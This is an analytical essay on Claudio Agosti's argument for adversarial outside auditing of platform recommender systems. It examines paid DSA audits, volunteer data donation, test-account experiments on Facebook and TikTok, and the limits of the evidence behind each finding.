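# Claudio Agosti's case for independent adversarial auditing of platforms

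## Why Agosti says platforms cannot audit themselves

Claudio Agosti is an Italian programmer and digital rights activist who has spent the past decade investigating how large online platforms decide what people see. He focuses on recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products on a user's screen. He argues that the companies running these systems can't be trusted to judge them, and that outsiders should examine them without needing anyone's permission. The EU has since made yearly audits compulsory for the largest platforms, but each platform picks and pays its own auditor, so his argument is relevant to the current law.

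Agosti came to platform auditing from computer security. The journalist Fanta describes him in *Facebook's Algorithm Shapes Our Lives. This Hacker Wants to Find Out How* as a self-taught hacker who left university after a few months in 1999. In 2006 he joined HackingTeam, an Italian maker of surveillance software, where he broke into clients' networks to show them their weak points. He left soon after, and in 2008 he helped found the Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights association, where he worked on GlobaLeaks, a tool for anonymous whistleblowing.

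In 2016 Agosti started Tracking Exposed, a collective that wrote free software for studying platforms from the outside. While running it, he became a research associate at the University of Amsterdam, where a European Research Council grant paid for making the software usable by other researchers. The collective closed in 2023. Its main successor is AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms. The AI Forensics *About us* page lists Agosti, Marc Faddoul and Salvatore Romano as its founders and 2021 as its founding year. It now lists Agosti as an adviser, so the organisation's publications don't necessarily reflect his views. A smaller offshoot, the Reverse Engineering Task Force, reverse-engineers the apps that manage delivery riders and other gig workers, work he continues at Reversing.works.

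People use the word "audit" for three different arrangements. In a self-assessment, or first-party audit, a company examines its own system. In a commissioned audit, or second-party audit, the company chooses and pays an outside firm to examine it. In an adversarial audit, or third-party audit, the examiners have no contract with the company and don't need its cooperation. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess their risks, pay for yearly audits and give researchers access to data. It uses the phrase "independent audit" for the commissioned kind, which causes much confusion.

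The methods of adversarial auditing mostly go back to a list that Christian Sandvig and colleagues drew up in 2014. They described five designs: read the code, ask users what they saw, scrape the platform with automated queries, run false accounts, or recruit real people as testers. Agosti's teams built on the designs that need no help from the company. Scraping automatically collects what a website or app displays. A sock-puppet account is a test account that researchers create and control to see what the system shows it. In data donation, volunteers share records of what a platform showed them, often through a browser extension, so the data doesn't depend on their memory as questionnaire answers would. Agosti calls the three methods together "Collective Observation".

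### The argument in four steps

Agosti has not set his case out formally. Most of the pieces are in the essay with which he closed Tracking Exposed, *Everything I've learned about holding algorithmic power to account* (2023), and they fit together like this:

1. Recommender systems act as social policies, so the public may scrutinise them.
2. The companies that run them lack the incentive to "mark their own homework".
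3. The data those companies supply can be limited, and they can withdraw it.
4. Outsiders therefore have to collect their own.

Agosti's moral argument depends on the claim about social policies, which he states more than he defends. His reasons are in the Tracking Exposed manifesto, which he signed in July 2018. He wrote there that ranking systems conceal judgments that affect how ideas and culture spread, and that users have not given informed consent to those judgments and have no real option to refuse them. He concluded that algorithms should count as "an extension of our will", which people can build, change and swap.

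Personalisation means differences in what users see that result from what the system has recorded or inferred about them. Each user sees one version, and only the company can see them all. Newspaper editors also make hidden judgments, and nobody sends auditors into newsrooms, but every reader gets the same front page and can complain about it. The lack of a shared version seems to me a better ground for scrutinising platforms than the analogy with policy.

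In 2020 Agosti and Urbano Reviglio, of the University of Bologna, used the term "algorithmic sovereignty" for the larger goal that auditing serves. They meant a person's moral right to control their own algorithmic life, and the right and capacity of citizens and democratic institutions to decide how personalisation works. In the weak form, states negotiate technical conditions with the platforms, while in the strong form, people own the algorithms in common. They held that auditing requires a filter to return the same result when someone runs it twice. Neural networks that keep updating their internal state don't meet this requirement, which rules out certain analyses. Agosti and Reviglio also conceded that most research on "filter bubbles" was inconclusive, and that users given more control might well keep the defaults.

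Agosti argues that platforms find ways around accountability even as the rules tighten, though he mentions well-intentioned people inside them. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) offer some support in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, based on their meetings with platforms. Company representatives were reluctant to share data directly, and one suggestion was that researchers state their hypotheses and let the platform run the tests, a model known as "independence by permission".

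The same authors recount what can go wrong with it. Meta worked with about two dozen prominent academics on research around the 2020 US presidential election. A later independent study found that the resulting work made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are, because it did not reveal temporary changes to the algorithm during the study. Nobody had to falsify a number for that to happen. (Pierri and his co-authors want more data from platforms, so they have a stake in the matter too.)

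The usual official source of platform data is an API, which lets outside software request data on terms the company sets. Agosti reports that few of the recommendations YouTube's API returned matched those on users' screens. He also objects that researchers who rely on company data usually end up analysing posts and the people who interact with them, which he calls "a way to study people, and not platforms". Even a perfectly accurate dataset of this kind could reveal nothing about how the platform ranks content. Pierri and colleagues note that platforms have also been restricting access to data, partly to keep rival AI developers from training on it.

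### The case against audits the client pays for

A platform could accept all of this and offer to hire an outside auditor, which is roughly the DSA's solution. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission and pay for an audit every year.

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, rather than Agosti personally, replied in June 2023 with *The DSA's Delegated Acts should strengthen a diverse auditing ecosystem*, a submission to the European Commission, which was then drafting the detailed audit rules. AlgorithmWatch is a research and advocacy group that had run its own data donation projects. The two groups' main worry was that even a well-meaning auditor has a financial reason to please a client whose contract it wants to keep, and they pointed out that this still happens in financial auditing. They called the likely result "audit-washing",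 the use of a weak or captured audit to make a system look accountable.

They had three further complaints. The audits would go to large consultancies, which often lack expertise in human rights and answer to shareholders. The draft rules left platforms to check that their auditors were competent and independent, while academics who wanted data faced far more elaborate vetting. Platforms could also redact the published reports on broad grounds such as confidentiality, and no one was responsible for checking whether the redactions were proportionate.

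They proposed paying outside auditors from a source the platforms don't control. The Commission or national regulators would set aside part of the supervisory fees that the largest platforms already owe, and non-profits could apply for it. Both groups would be natural applicants, which is a reason to read the proposal with some care but hardly refutes the point about who pays. Outside auditors also depend on funders, and a foundation that loses interest can end an investigation just as a client can. Agosti thanks the Mozilla Foundation, the European Research Council and several other funders.

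As safeguards, the law bars fees that depend on the result, auditors who sold the platform other services in the previous twelve months, and engagements longer than ten consecutive years (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). But it lets the platform choose its auditor.

### What the paid audits have delivered

The first reports came out in late 2024 and covered 19 services. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of them, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. A second round followed in late 2025. The most complete count is KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), whose publisher is itself one of the auditors:

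| KPMG's count | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

As the second row shows, 19 of the 23 services in the 2025 round got a negative overall opinion. Zornetta, who studied all 19 first-round reports, writes that they identified material inaccuracies in the transparency disclosures of nearly every platform. These findings weigh against the strong version of the audit-washing charge, that paid auditors simply approve their clients. The inaccuracies are also some of the best evidence for Agosti's point about homework, because the companies published those disclosures about themselves.

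Which obligations the auditors marked down matters more than how often they did so. By KPMG's count, the hardest obligation in 2025 was to tell people promptly what had been decided about content they reported and how to contest the decision. Auditors gave a negative opinion on it in 43% of reports. They gave none on the DSA's specific rules for recommender systems. Wikipedia had the highest share of negative opinions of any service, and the adult site Stripchat had none. This ranking probably reflects how well each service documents its procedures rather than how much it harms the public.

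KPMG describes the trend as steady improvement. That may be right, but the percentages for single obligations leave out the cases in which auditors reached no conclusion, and those cases are often the important ones. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, lists 14 provisions on which EY reached no conclusion in its first audit of Facebook, including the core duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. EY explained that the Commission was investigating and might hold contrary evidence, but Holznagel finds no legal basis for withholding a conclusion on those grounds.

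He is just as critical of what EY did examine. For its criteria, the firm mostly copied the legal text and added Meta's own definitions of the unclear terms. Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation, whom Zornetta quotes, had warned that companies would supply the "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework". In its YouTube report, EY stated that it was offering no opinion or assurance of any kind about how the algorithmic systems were designed, run or monitored. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements elsewhere. For someone with Agosti's concerns, this is close to declaring that the audit skipped those systems.

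A closer reading of four first-round reports points the same way. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok tested identical obligations:

- **YouTube:** EY stated that it had validated the sorting of minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", and gave no accuracy figure.
- **Facebook and Instagram:** EY accepted the age users had stated as "reasonable certainty" about their age.
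- **TikTok:** KPMG admitted that it could not get enough evidence to tell whether users' recommendation settings had worked throughout the period.

TikTok fared worst, and its auditor openly acknowledged the limits of its test. Solarova and her co-authors could read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain better tests.

X is the clearest case of a client's power over its auditor. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to issue negative opinions on systemic risk management, and it did so while the Commission was investigating. Albert describes how X then declined to carry out the recommendations and replaced FTI with BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions on matters under investigation. BDO withheld them. The DSA allows a change of auditor, and X may have had other reasons, but AlgorithmWatch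 and AI Forensics had warned of just this sequence. FTI's own audit was also imperfect. As Zornetta notes, it found X compliant with the duty to give researchers access to public data, although the Commission's preliminary charges had alleged the opposite.

The third round is only now appearing. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row, rejecting the company's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks. A paid auditor can therefore contradict its client and keep the job, but Pornhub has still not introduced the checks. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) records that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, which brings a generative AI service under the audit duty. The Commission opened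 an evaluation of the whole law on 4 December, but *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* (European Commission) does not single out the audit provisions for review.

### What only an insider can see

The strongest reply to Agosti is that an auditor inside the company can ask for evidence that someone watching a feed from outside can't see. This includes the code, the logs of what millions of users saw, and the results of experiments in which the company shows different versions of a feed to different groups and measures what changes. Those experiments are probably the best evidence of what a ranking change does to people, and outsiders can't reproduce them with any number of test accounts.

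In *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, a statement that accompanied their submission, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics acknowledge that paid auditors get privileged access to internal systems, staff and data. Auditors have used this access at least a little. Holznagel cites a passage according to which EY inspected the code and model documentation of YouTube's recommender and found that the main parameters matched the public explanation. An outsider could not have checked that. Agosti has also been modest about what outsiders can find out. According to Fanta, he told a hacker congress in Leipzig that his project did not aim to reverse engineer Facebook's algorithm, because no one could guess all its variables.

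However, access helps only if auditors use it. The EU's audit rules require tests of algorithms only where the auditor has "reasonable doubts", and Holznagel thinks the published research on recommender systems should have raised plenty. The first-round auditors could have asked for internal experiments, but their public reports give little sign that they did, and outside readers cannot find out.

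Agosti's premises concern motive and the control of data, and they support a narrower conclusion than his rhetoric sometimes suggests. They show that inside audits are insufficient, because if the company chooses the examiner and supplies the evidence, someone else needs a way to check the result. Solarova and colleagues reach a similar view from a different starting point, and propose adding tests with simulated users to the official audits. Agosti's premises do not show that a competent examiner with access to the code would learn nothing, and FTI's work on X and Pornhub shows that such an examiner can reach unwelcome findings even when the audited company is paying.

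AI Forensics also holds the narrower position. It and AlgorithmWatch welcomed Article 40 of the DSA, which gives vetted researchers a legal route to platform data. The two groups asked for a wider range of auditors but did not ask for an end to the paid ones. They also wanted vetted researchers to be able to read the paid auditors' reports without redactions, which suggests they saw some value in those reports.

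## What volunteers' donated data showed and could not show

Agosti recorded what appeared on people's own screens instead of relying on company data. He began by writing a browser extension for Facebook. Fanta reports that thousands of people had installed it by 2019. A YouTube version followed.

### How the extensions worked

While a volunteer scrolled through Facebook, the extension copied the HTML (the code from which a browser draws a page) of every post marked "Public". It left out the content of posts that friends had shared only with each other. According to Facebook Tracking Exposed's *Privacy Statement* (2019), it also recorded the volunteer's Facebook user ID, the country indicated by their internet address, and the time and position of every post in the feed. Researchers could therefore see where a private post had appeared but not what it contained. This protected the volunteers'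 friends. But in January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour interactions with friends and family over public content, so the extension missed much of what the new ranking was meant to promote.

The YouTube extension worked in four steps, which Tracking Exposed set out for volunteers:

1. The extension creates a pair of cryptographic keys in the browser. The keys prove which records belong to which volunteer, so the project needs no name, email address or Google account.
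2. When the volunteer opens a video and YouTube has loaded its suggestions, the extension copies the page's HTML, signs it and sends it to a server in Germany.
3. A program on the server, called a parser, extracts the useful fields. These include the title of the video on screen and, for each suggested video, its channel, length and place in the list, and whether YouTube had labelled it "recommended for you".
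4. The server files the result under a pseudonym made of three foods, such as pizza-broccoli-tangelo.

Parsers break easily because they rely on page layouts that the platform can change at any time. In the *35c3 transcript* (2018), the script of his talk to the Leipzig hacker congress, Agosti describes waking up to find that his Facebook parser had extracted nothing. He would then repair it and rerun it on the stored pages. Facebook had also added decoy text to every post, which made advertisements harder to identify. Although the project was built on open code, he kept his newest parser in an unlisted repository so that Facebook couldn't study it.

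Agosti had ruled out reverse engineering Facebook's algorithm. He also said in the talk that volunteers' feeds differed in too many ways to compare easily, so his team used fabricated profiles for controlled comparisons. The volunteers' data still allowed simple counts. From about 20,000 timelines, Agosti calculated that advertisements made up roughly a tenth of what people saw in January 2018, and that the share seemed to rise in April. In one cluster of timelines the share was around 30%, but he couldn't tell whether these came from a few users or many.

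### The March 2020 YouTube test

The best-documented use of the YouTube extension is *YTTREX* (Sanna, Romano and colleagues, 2020), a study Agosti co-wrote. The team suspected that YouTube was removing COVID-19 conspiracy theories from its recommendations more thoroughly in English than in other languages. Their data could neither confirm nor reject this, and the paper became a study of personalisation instead.

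Sixty-eight volunteers answered a call on the project's website. On 25 and 26 March 2020 they opened five BBC videos about preventing COVID-19, in Chinese, Spanish, English, Portuguese and Arabic. Tracking Exposed told them to scroll down each page, wait ten seconds and close it. They could repeat the sequence and choose whether to log in to YouTube. The researchers analysed the first 20 recommendations beside each video. They also requested 50 related videos per language from YouTube's official API to compare with what the volunteers had seen.

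Of the videos YouTube recommended, 57% appeared only once in the data and about 17% more than five times. For logged-in volunteers, the API returned only 11% of the recommended videos. At that rate, about 2 of the 20 recommendations on a logged-in volunteer's screen would also have been in the API's list. Sanna and colleagues concluded that "the filter bubble is real" and that API data can't be used to study personalisation.

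### What the official APIs leave out

The conclusion about the API holds up well, because a small group of volunteers is enough to show that its lists of related videos were a poor substitute for the ones users actually saw. Other researchers had used the API's lists to map how content spreads on YouTube.

However, the mismatch doesn't show that YouTube falsified anything. The API's answer ignored individual viewing history, so it was unlikely to match recommendations that took it into account. Sanna and colleagues reasonably described the API data as a generic picture of an ideal user who would be hard to find in reality. Tracking Exposed had been less careful the year before. Its *Quick tour on YouTube algorithm* compared the API's list with what viewers saw on their screens for the song "Gangnam Style", found only 14 videos in common, and concluded that "YouTube can't be trusted".

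Nobody can repeat the 2020 comparison through the API, because YouTube removed the related-videos function in 2023. Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, instead tested the API's search function by running identical searches every five days for twelve weeks on six topics, including Brexit and the 2014 World Cup. The searches covered only videos uploaded within a fixed period in the past, so the results should hardly have changed, but in the worst cases the first and last sets shared only about 46% of their videos. Deletions can't explain this, since videos missing from earlier results turned up in later ones. Looking up a known video by its ID gave consistent answers, so the fault lay in the search function rather than the whole API.

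On TikTok, even looking up known videos can fail. For *TikTok's Research API*, a report published by AI Forensics, Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) started with donated records that listed about 260,000 videos. The API at first returned nothing for 70,239 of them. The team scraped TikTok to check which of these were still public, and found that one deleted video in a batch of 100 requests could make the API omit public ones too. Even after they repeated the requests in new batches and one by one, about one in eight of the donated videos was public but unavailable through the API.

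Slightly more than half of the missing items were advertisements or came from creators in Canada, whom TikTok openly excludes. The team couldn't account for most of the others. The missing items also included videos that TikTok itself had posted, such as its chief executive's response to the proposed US ban, which had more than 30 million views. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues did not allege a motive, and TikTok had not publicly explained the omissions when they published.

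This is probably the best use yet found for donated data. A researcher who requests all videos with a certain hashtag from an API can't tell which ones are missing from the results. Donated records list videos that certainly exist, so the researcher can see which of them the API leaves out. The volunteers don't need to be typical users, because the API's failure to return a public video is a fault no matter who watched it.

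AI Forensics wants researchers to be free to check TikTok's research API by scraping the platform. This works well for a single video, but scraped search results have their own biases. *WhichTok?* (Jeon, Moy and colleagues, 2026) compared the API with two scraping tools throughout August 2025. All three agreed closely only when retrieving a named user's videos. For hashtags and keywords, the study could compare the API with only one scraper, Apify, and the two returned very different collections, covering different periods and videos of different popularity. The researchers couldn't tell which source was closest to the truth, because no outsider has a complete record of TikTok to compare them with.

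### Personalisation or chance

The claim that "the filter bubble is real" is much weaker. Most people take "filter bubble" to mean that a platform shows them information that suits their existing views. Sanna and colleagues use it for any direct effect of personalisation, and they didn't analyse what the recommended videos contained. Their data are consistent with the volunteers having received 68 different selections of sound medical advice.

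Even in this looser sense, scattered recommendations need not come from personalisation. Suppose YouTube treats all 68 viewers alike, filling 13 of each viewer's 20 slots at random from 70 popular videos and the other seven at random from 700 obscure ones. On average, about 58% of the videos that appear at all will appear exactly once, and about 17% will appear more than five times. These are almost the study's figures. YouTube doesn't work like this, but the published percentages can't rule it out. The example also shows why 57% sounds more dramatic than it is. The videos that appear once fill less than a fifth of the slots, because the popular ones are each shown to many viewers.

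Sanna and colleagues proposed measuring the strength of a filter bubble with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. They found that YouTube's distribution of recommendations across videos scored above 0.5, but the imaginary lottery would too. They found the same uneven pattern whether or not people had logged in, which is evidence against the idea that the pattern measures how much YouTube has recorded about someone.

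Timing is another problem, because the volunteers made their visits over two days in the first weeks of a pandemic, when news channels were constantly uploading new videos. Someone who opened the BBC video on the second evening might well have seen different recommendations from someone who opened it on the first morning, even if YouTube had treated them the same.

Makhortykh and Urman (2020), in *The Great Randomizer*, found direct evidence that chance also affects recommendations. They ran 200 simulated users who watched videos about a far-right attack in the German city of Halle, and users with identical histories and behaviour still received very different recommendations. The 2020 volunteer study contains one better sign of personalisation, since some videos appeared only to people whose browsers used English, but adapting to someone's language is very different from confining them to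 a bubble.

Agosti's group knew about this difficulty. Slides by Agosti, Beraldo and colleagues (2019) from a summer school in Amsterdam include the research question "How can we distinguish between personalization and randomness?" A small experiment at the same summer school, described in Tracking Exposed's *Quick tour on ytTREX technology*, partly answered this question. Ten students in one room opened the same video at the same time, on their own computers but through the same internet connection. They first used freshly installed browsers, with no cookies and no login. Most of the 20 recommendations were the same for everyone, and the main exceptions were shown to two students whose computers were set up in Korean and French. When the students repeated the test in their everyday browsers, logged in to Google, most recommendations were each shown to only one student.

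Unlike the 2020 study, the test with ten students in one room included a logged-out round, in which YouTube had little information about the viewers and everyone watched at the same moment. The recommendation lists varied little in that round. If chance explained the differences between lists, these should have differed as well, so the students' results are better evidence of personalisation than those from 68 volunteers around the world. Makhortykh and Urman found far more randomness, however, perhaps because small differences add up over a series of videos.

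The sample was only ten students. They changed their browser and their login at the same time, so the effect of the account can't be separated from that of old cookies. Tracking Exposed also doesn't report repeating the logged-in round, which would have shown whether the same account got the same list twice.

The group also read too much into some of its other results. In clean browsers, YouTube showed no suggestions labelled "recommended for you" beside a video about the British politician Philip Hammond and Brexit, but showed a few beside a compilation of cute cats. When the students logged in, almost half of the suggestions beside the Hammond video carried the label. Tracking Exposed concluded from this that YouTube "knows what is political and what is not". One video of each kind can't establish that, because the two could differ in many other ways, such as age and audience.

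### Who volunteers

Sanna and colleagues called their study a proof of concept and declined to generalise from 68 people. They said the method depends on attracting enough volunteers, which they saw as a matter of outreach and campaigning. Tracking Exposed had told users the opposite in *How and why data is processed*: "In no way our success depends on how many people use this". That may be true for someone curious about their own recommendations, but comparing recommendations between people requires many volunteers.

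Volunteers who answer a call on an activist website are also unlikely to be typical YouTube users. To protect their privacy, the project didn't ask for age, gender or politics, so it couldn't check how they differed from the public or adjust the results. The extension also worked mainly on desktop computers and missed YouTube's mobile app. Masters of Media's *YourTube* (2021), a project that used the extension to collect YouTube homepages, argued that this mattered little in its case because the desktop homepage reflects what the account does on other devices.

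Most recent research on donors concerns a different kind of donation, in which people use their right under the GDPR to download their records from a platform and give researchers a copy. These records can cover activity on phones as well as computers. But the company produces the file, so researchers again depend on what it chooses to include.

Few people donate their data when asked. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, asked more than 900 German Facebook users for theirs. Around 80% were willing, but only about a third of those managed to donate it. *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) found that fewer people donate when asked for a longer period of data, largely because the platform takes longer to deliver the file.

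The German study *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* followed 2,318 members of an online panel, who could earn five euros for a first donation. About 13% donated some data, and fewer than 8% of the YouTube users donated their YouTube data. When the researchers asked again about six months later, 68% of the original donors gave nothing. About one donor in eight deleted some records before donating the rest, and these donors were younger on average. Facebook also changed the structure of its files during the second round, which made an unknown number of donations unusable, much as platform changes can break Agosti's parsers.

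How far this distorts the findings depends on the question. In *How Representative Are Data Donations?*, Bruns (2026) reports on a conference talk by Ernesto de León, whose project invited about 4,600 people from an existing random sample of the Dutch population and so already had a good deal of information about those who refused. About 500 donated. They were older and better educated than the rest, had better digital skills, trusted science more and leaned less to the left. Even so, the links between people's characteristics and their use of news, social media and search engines were often similar in both groups, though a few changed direction. De León concluded that donation studies are more robust than critics had assumed.

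That is encouraging for research on how one thing varies with another, such as whether older people read more news online. It is less helpful for estimating totals and averages, such as Agosti's advertising figure. If the people who installed his extension saw more or fewer advertisements than other Facebook users, collecting another 20,000 of their timelines would not have corrected the estimate.

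## What test accounts and scraping showed and could not show

Sock-puppet experiments allow controlled comparisons that volunteers' feeds don't. Researchers make the accounts as alike as possible, vary one thing, such as the pages an account likes or the country it connects from, and record what the platform shows each account. They also need identical accounts for comparison, because chance alone can produce quite different recommendations, as Makhortykh and Urman found on YouTube. If the feeds differ by more than those of the identical accounts, the thing the researchers varied probably caused the difference.

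### Six accounts and an Italian election

Agosti helped run an experiment of this kind on Facebook before the Italian general election of 4 March 2018. *Biases in the Facebook News Feed* (Hargreaves, Agosti and colleagues, 2018) describes six accounts that had no friends and followed the same 30 public pages. Italian voters had picked the pages, six for each of five orientations: left, centre-left, right, far right and the Five Star Movement, which went on to win the most votes. Five of the accounts also liked the pages of one orientation each, while the sixth, the "undecided" account, liked nothing.

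From 10 January to 6 March, a browser extension scrolled through each feed every hour from 7 am to 7 pm and saved the posts. This should have produced 728 snapshots per account. But computers lost power, and Facebook or the browser sometimes showed a prompt that a person had to answer. *Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines* (Hargreaves, Agosti and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the study, reports that 504 to 674 snapshots were collected per account. The team averaged over snapshots to allow for the gaps.

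To measure bias, the researchers also needed an unfiltered feed for comparison. They downloaded all the posts from the 30 pages through Facebook's API and modelled a feed in which each new post enters at the top and pushes the others down. In that feed, a page that publishes 10% of the posts holds the top position 10% of the time. If Facebook gives it the top position 25% of the time, its bias is +15 percentage points. In this model, the chance that a page appears anywhere in the first K positions is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the page's share of the posts. For a page with a 10% share and a feed of ten positions, that is about 65%.

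The baseline came from an official API, the kind of source Agosti distrusts. If the API had left out some of a page's posts, Facebook would have appeared to favour that page more than it did.

Hargreaves and colleagues found that filtering was strongest in the top position of the feed. Pages that the centre-left account had liked supplied more than 70% of its top posts. The far-right account was an exception, since centre-left posts were the most common in its feed. Far-right posts made up only about a quarter, though that was still a larger share than in any other account's feed. The undecided account also received an uneven selection, which over-represented the Five Star Movement. The researchers concluded that Facebook's algorithm tends to reinforce the orientation people indicate through their likes.

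This is plausible, but the experiment had only one account per orientation, so it can't show how much two centre-left accounts would have differed from each other. The paper's confidence intervals don't measure that difference, because the researchers calculated them by resampling posts rather than accounts. They said they planned to add accounts with similar profiles. *The Invisible Curation of Content* (Ávila, Ortiz Freuler and Fagan, 2018), a Web Foundation study from the same year, used Agosti's tool. According to Agosti's summary in a mailing-list message, *Ancora sull' analisi dell'algoritmo di facebook*, users with identical profile details who followed the same news sites did not see the same stories. Some of the differences between the six Italian accounts could therefore be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain a bias that ran the same way in all six feeds, such as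 the one against the conservative newspaper Il Giornale.

The model's predictions fitted the observed feeds well, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the researchers had taken the rates at which posts reached each account from those same feeds. The simple model couldn't explain why filtering was strongest at the top of the feed, so the longer version of the paper replaced it with a model in which each post stays for its own length of time.

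### The hidden list of news sources

In the experiment, the centre-left newspaper La Repubblica appeared more often than Il Giornale in all six feeds, although Il Giornale published more posts. Agosti and Fabio Chiusi concluded at the time that nobody could explain such disparities without more of Facebook's data, according to *Facebook's Influence on Italy*, Privacy International's summary of their report.

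By 2023 Agosti was much more confident. In the essay that closed Tracking Exposed, he called the prominence of La Repubblica evidence of a secret Facebook list of credible news sources. He added that *An Ugly Truth*, a 2021 book by the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, had confirmed it. But the passage he quotes is about the days after the US presidential election of November 2020, when Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed to give more weight to "news ecosystem quality" scores, a secret internal ranking of publishers. The passage doesn't mention the Italian feeds. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) adds that these scores typically played a minor role in what people saw.

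Facebook also announced a plan to favour trusted publishers while the Italian experiment was running. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, wrote that tests would start in the United States. According to a later update, Facebook had begun applying the change in Italy by 2 July, four months after the experiment ended. In May a Facebook spokesman said that a survey on trust in news sources was not yet affecting feeds in Britain or the other countries where Facebook was running it, according to The Express Tribune's *Facebook asks European users which news sources they trust*.

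So the book confirms that Facebook secretly scored publishers, but not that it did so in Italy in early 2018. It may have, since the dates above come from Facebook. But the Italian data also has a more ordinary explanation. Agosti wrote that Facebook "inserted" La Repubblica into people's feeds, but all six accounts were following its page, and an algorithm that favours posts with many clicks and comments could easily rank a large newspaper's posts highly without any list.

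### TikTok in Russia

Tracking Exposed's 2022 investigations of TikTok produced much firmer results. On 4 March, just over a week after invading Ukraine, Russia made spreading "fake" news about its army a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Two days later TikTok suspended livestreaming and new uploads in Russia. Tracking Exposed was preparing to compare what TikTok showed Russian and Ukrainian users when its scrapers began to fail on searches from Russian internet addresses.

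For the report *TikTok content restriction in Russia* (2022), Romano, Faddoul and colleagues, including Agosti, opened TikTok in automated browsers that connected through Russian home internet addresses and Russian VPNs, services that route a connection through another computer. They compared the pages with what TikTok showed outside Russia. From Russia, the accounts of the BBC, the United Nations and the ten most-followed TikTok creators, as well as TikTok's own main account, contained no videos. McDonald's international account was also empty, but its Russian account worked, which suggests that TikTok was filtering by where an account was based rather than by what it posted.

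The empty pages also indicated who was responsible, because TikTok's servers still returned the account's basic details without its videos. If a Russian internet provider had been blocking TikTok, the servers would have been unreachable. Romano and colleagues correctly inferred that TikTok itself had imposed the unannounced restriction.

The report's best-known figure, that 95% of the content previously available in Russia had disappeared, is much less solid. The team estimated it from audience share, without counting videos. Russian users made up about 5% of TikTok's worldwide audience, so the researchers assumed that 95% of the content was foreign and now blocked. That assumption could be wrong, because people in different countries may post at different rates. Even if the estimate is right, it describes TikTok's whole catalogue, most of which no Russian would ever have watched. The change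 to an ordinary Russian user's feed was probably smaller, since people tend to watch videos in their own language. Tracking Exposed's press release, *TikTok blocks 95% of content for users in Russia*, called the figure an estimate in its text but not in its headline.

A second report followed in April. Tracking Exposed's *TikTok content restrictions in Russia* (2022) summarises its finding that TikTok enforced the upload ban inconsistently until 25 March. The group had tracked a sample of pro-war and anti-war hashtags. Before the ban the two sides were roughly equal, but 93.5% of the war-related videos uploaded during the period of inconsistent enforcement were pro-war. Tracking Exposed (2022) published the dataset and the code for the graph, so others could check the count. The cause of the shift is harder to establish, because the prison law came into force two days before the upload ban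 and would have silenced many critics of the war even if TikTok had changed nothing.

The third report, in August, relied on test accounts. On 25 July the researchers used an account that appeared to be in Russia to open the profile of Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. Then they followed Sputnik and looked at the For You page, TikTok's main feed of recommendations. Tracking Exposed's *Shadow-promotion* (2022) reports that the feed now offered a Sputnik video dated 17 May, which the upload ban should have kept off TikTok in Russia. The video still did not appear on Sputnik's profile. Seitz describes the same result for the BBC's account in *'A way to quietly get around the ban it implemented'*. The BBC's profile looked empty from Russia, but minutes after the researchers followed it, TikTok recommended a BBC video from May about the invasion.

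The tests show only that TikTok's ban didn't cover recommendations from accounts a user had followed. Tracking Exposed called this "shadow-promotion", which suggests that TikTok was deliberately pushing banned videos. TikTok might have wanted to keep Russian users interested, as the group suggested, or its engineers might have applied the filter to profile pages and forgotten the feed. The group also concluded that the behaviour had begun between May and July, because its earlier investigations hadn't found it. That conclusion is justified only if its researchers had followed accounts in the same way in the earlier tests.

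### How TikTok responded

When Bateman asked about the March report for *TikTok's ban on foreign content in Russia*, a TikTok spokesperson pointed to the company's 6 March statement, which mentioned livestreams and new uploads but not foreign videos. In April, TikTok told the *Washington Post* that it had been blocking all foreign content since 6 March. Asked about the gaps in the upload ban, a spokesperson said that "we continue working to enforce those changes". Faddoul told the Mozilla Foundation, which had funded the work, that TikTok acknowledged the block only after journalists followed up on the investigation. By the end of June, the restriction was in TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2022).

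In a 2022 letter, six US senators cited the April figures and asked TikTok's chief executive whether the company would remove Russian state media and what it had done about the pro-war videos. Agosti writes that the reports forced TikTok to change or clarify its policy each time and helped lead to the congressional hearings of 2023. The admission about foreign content supports his claim that TikTok clarified its policy, but the evidence that its behaviour changed is weaker. Tracking Exposed noted on 20 April that the videos used in its report were still online. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, later reported that people in Russia could still sometimes see foreign videos, although TikTok had not officially changed its position.

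### Whether something happens and how often

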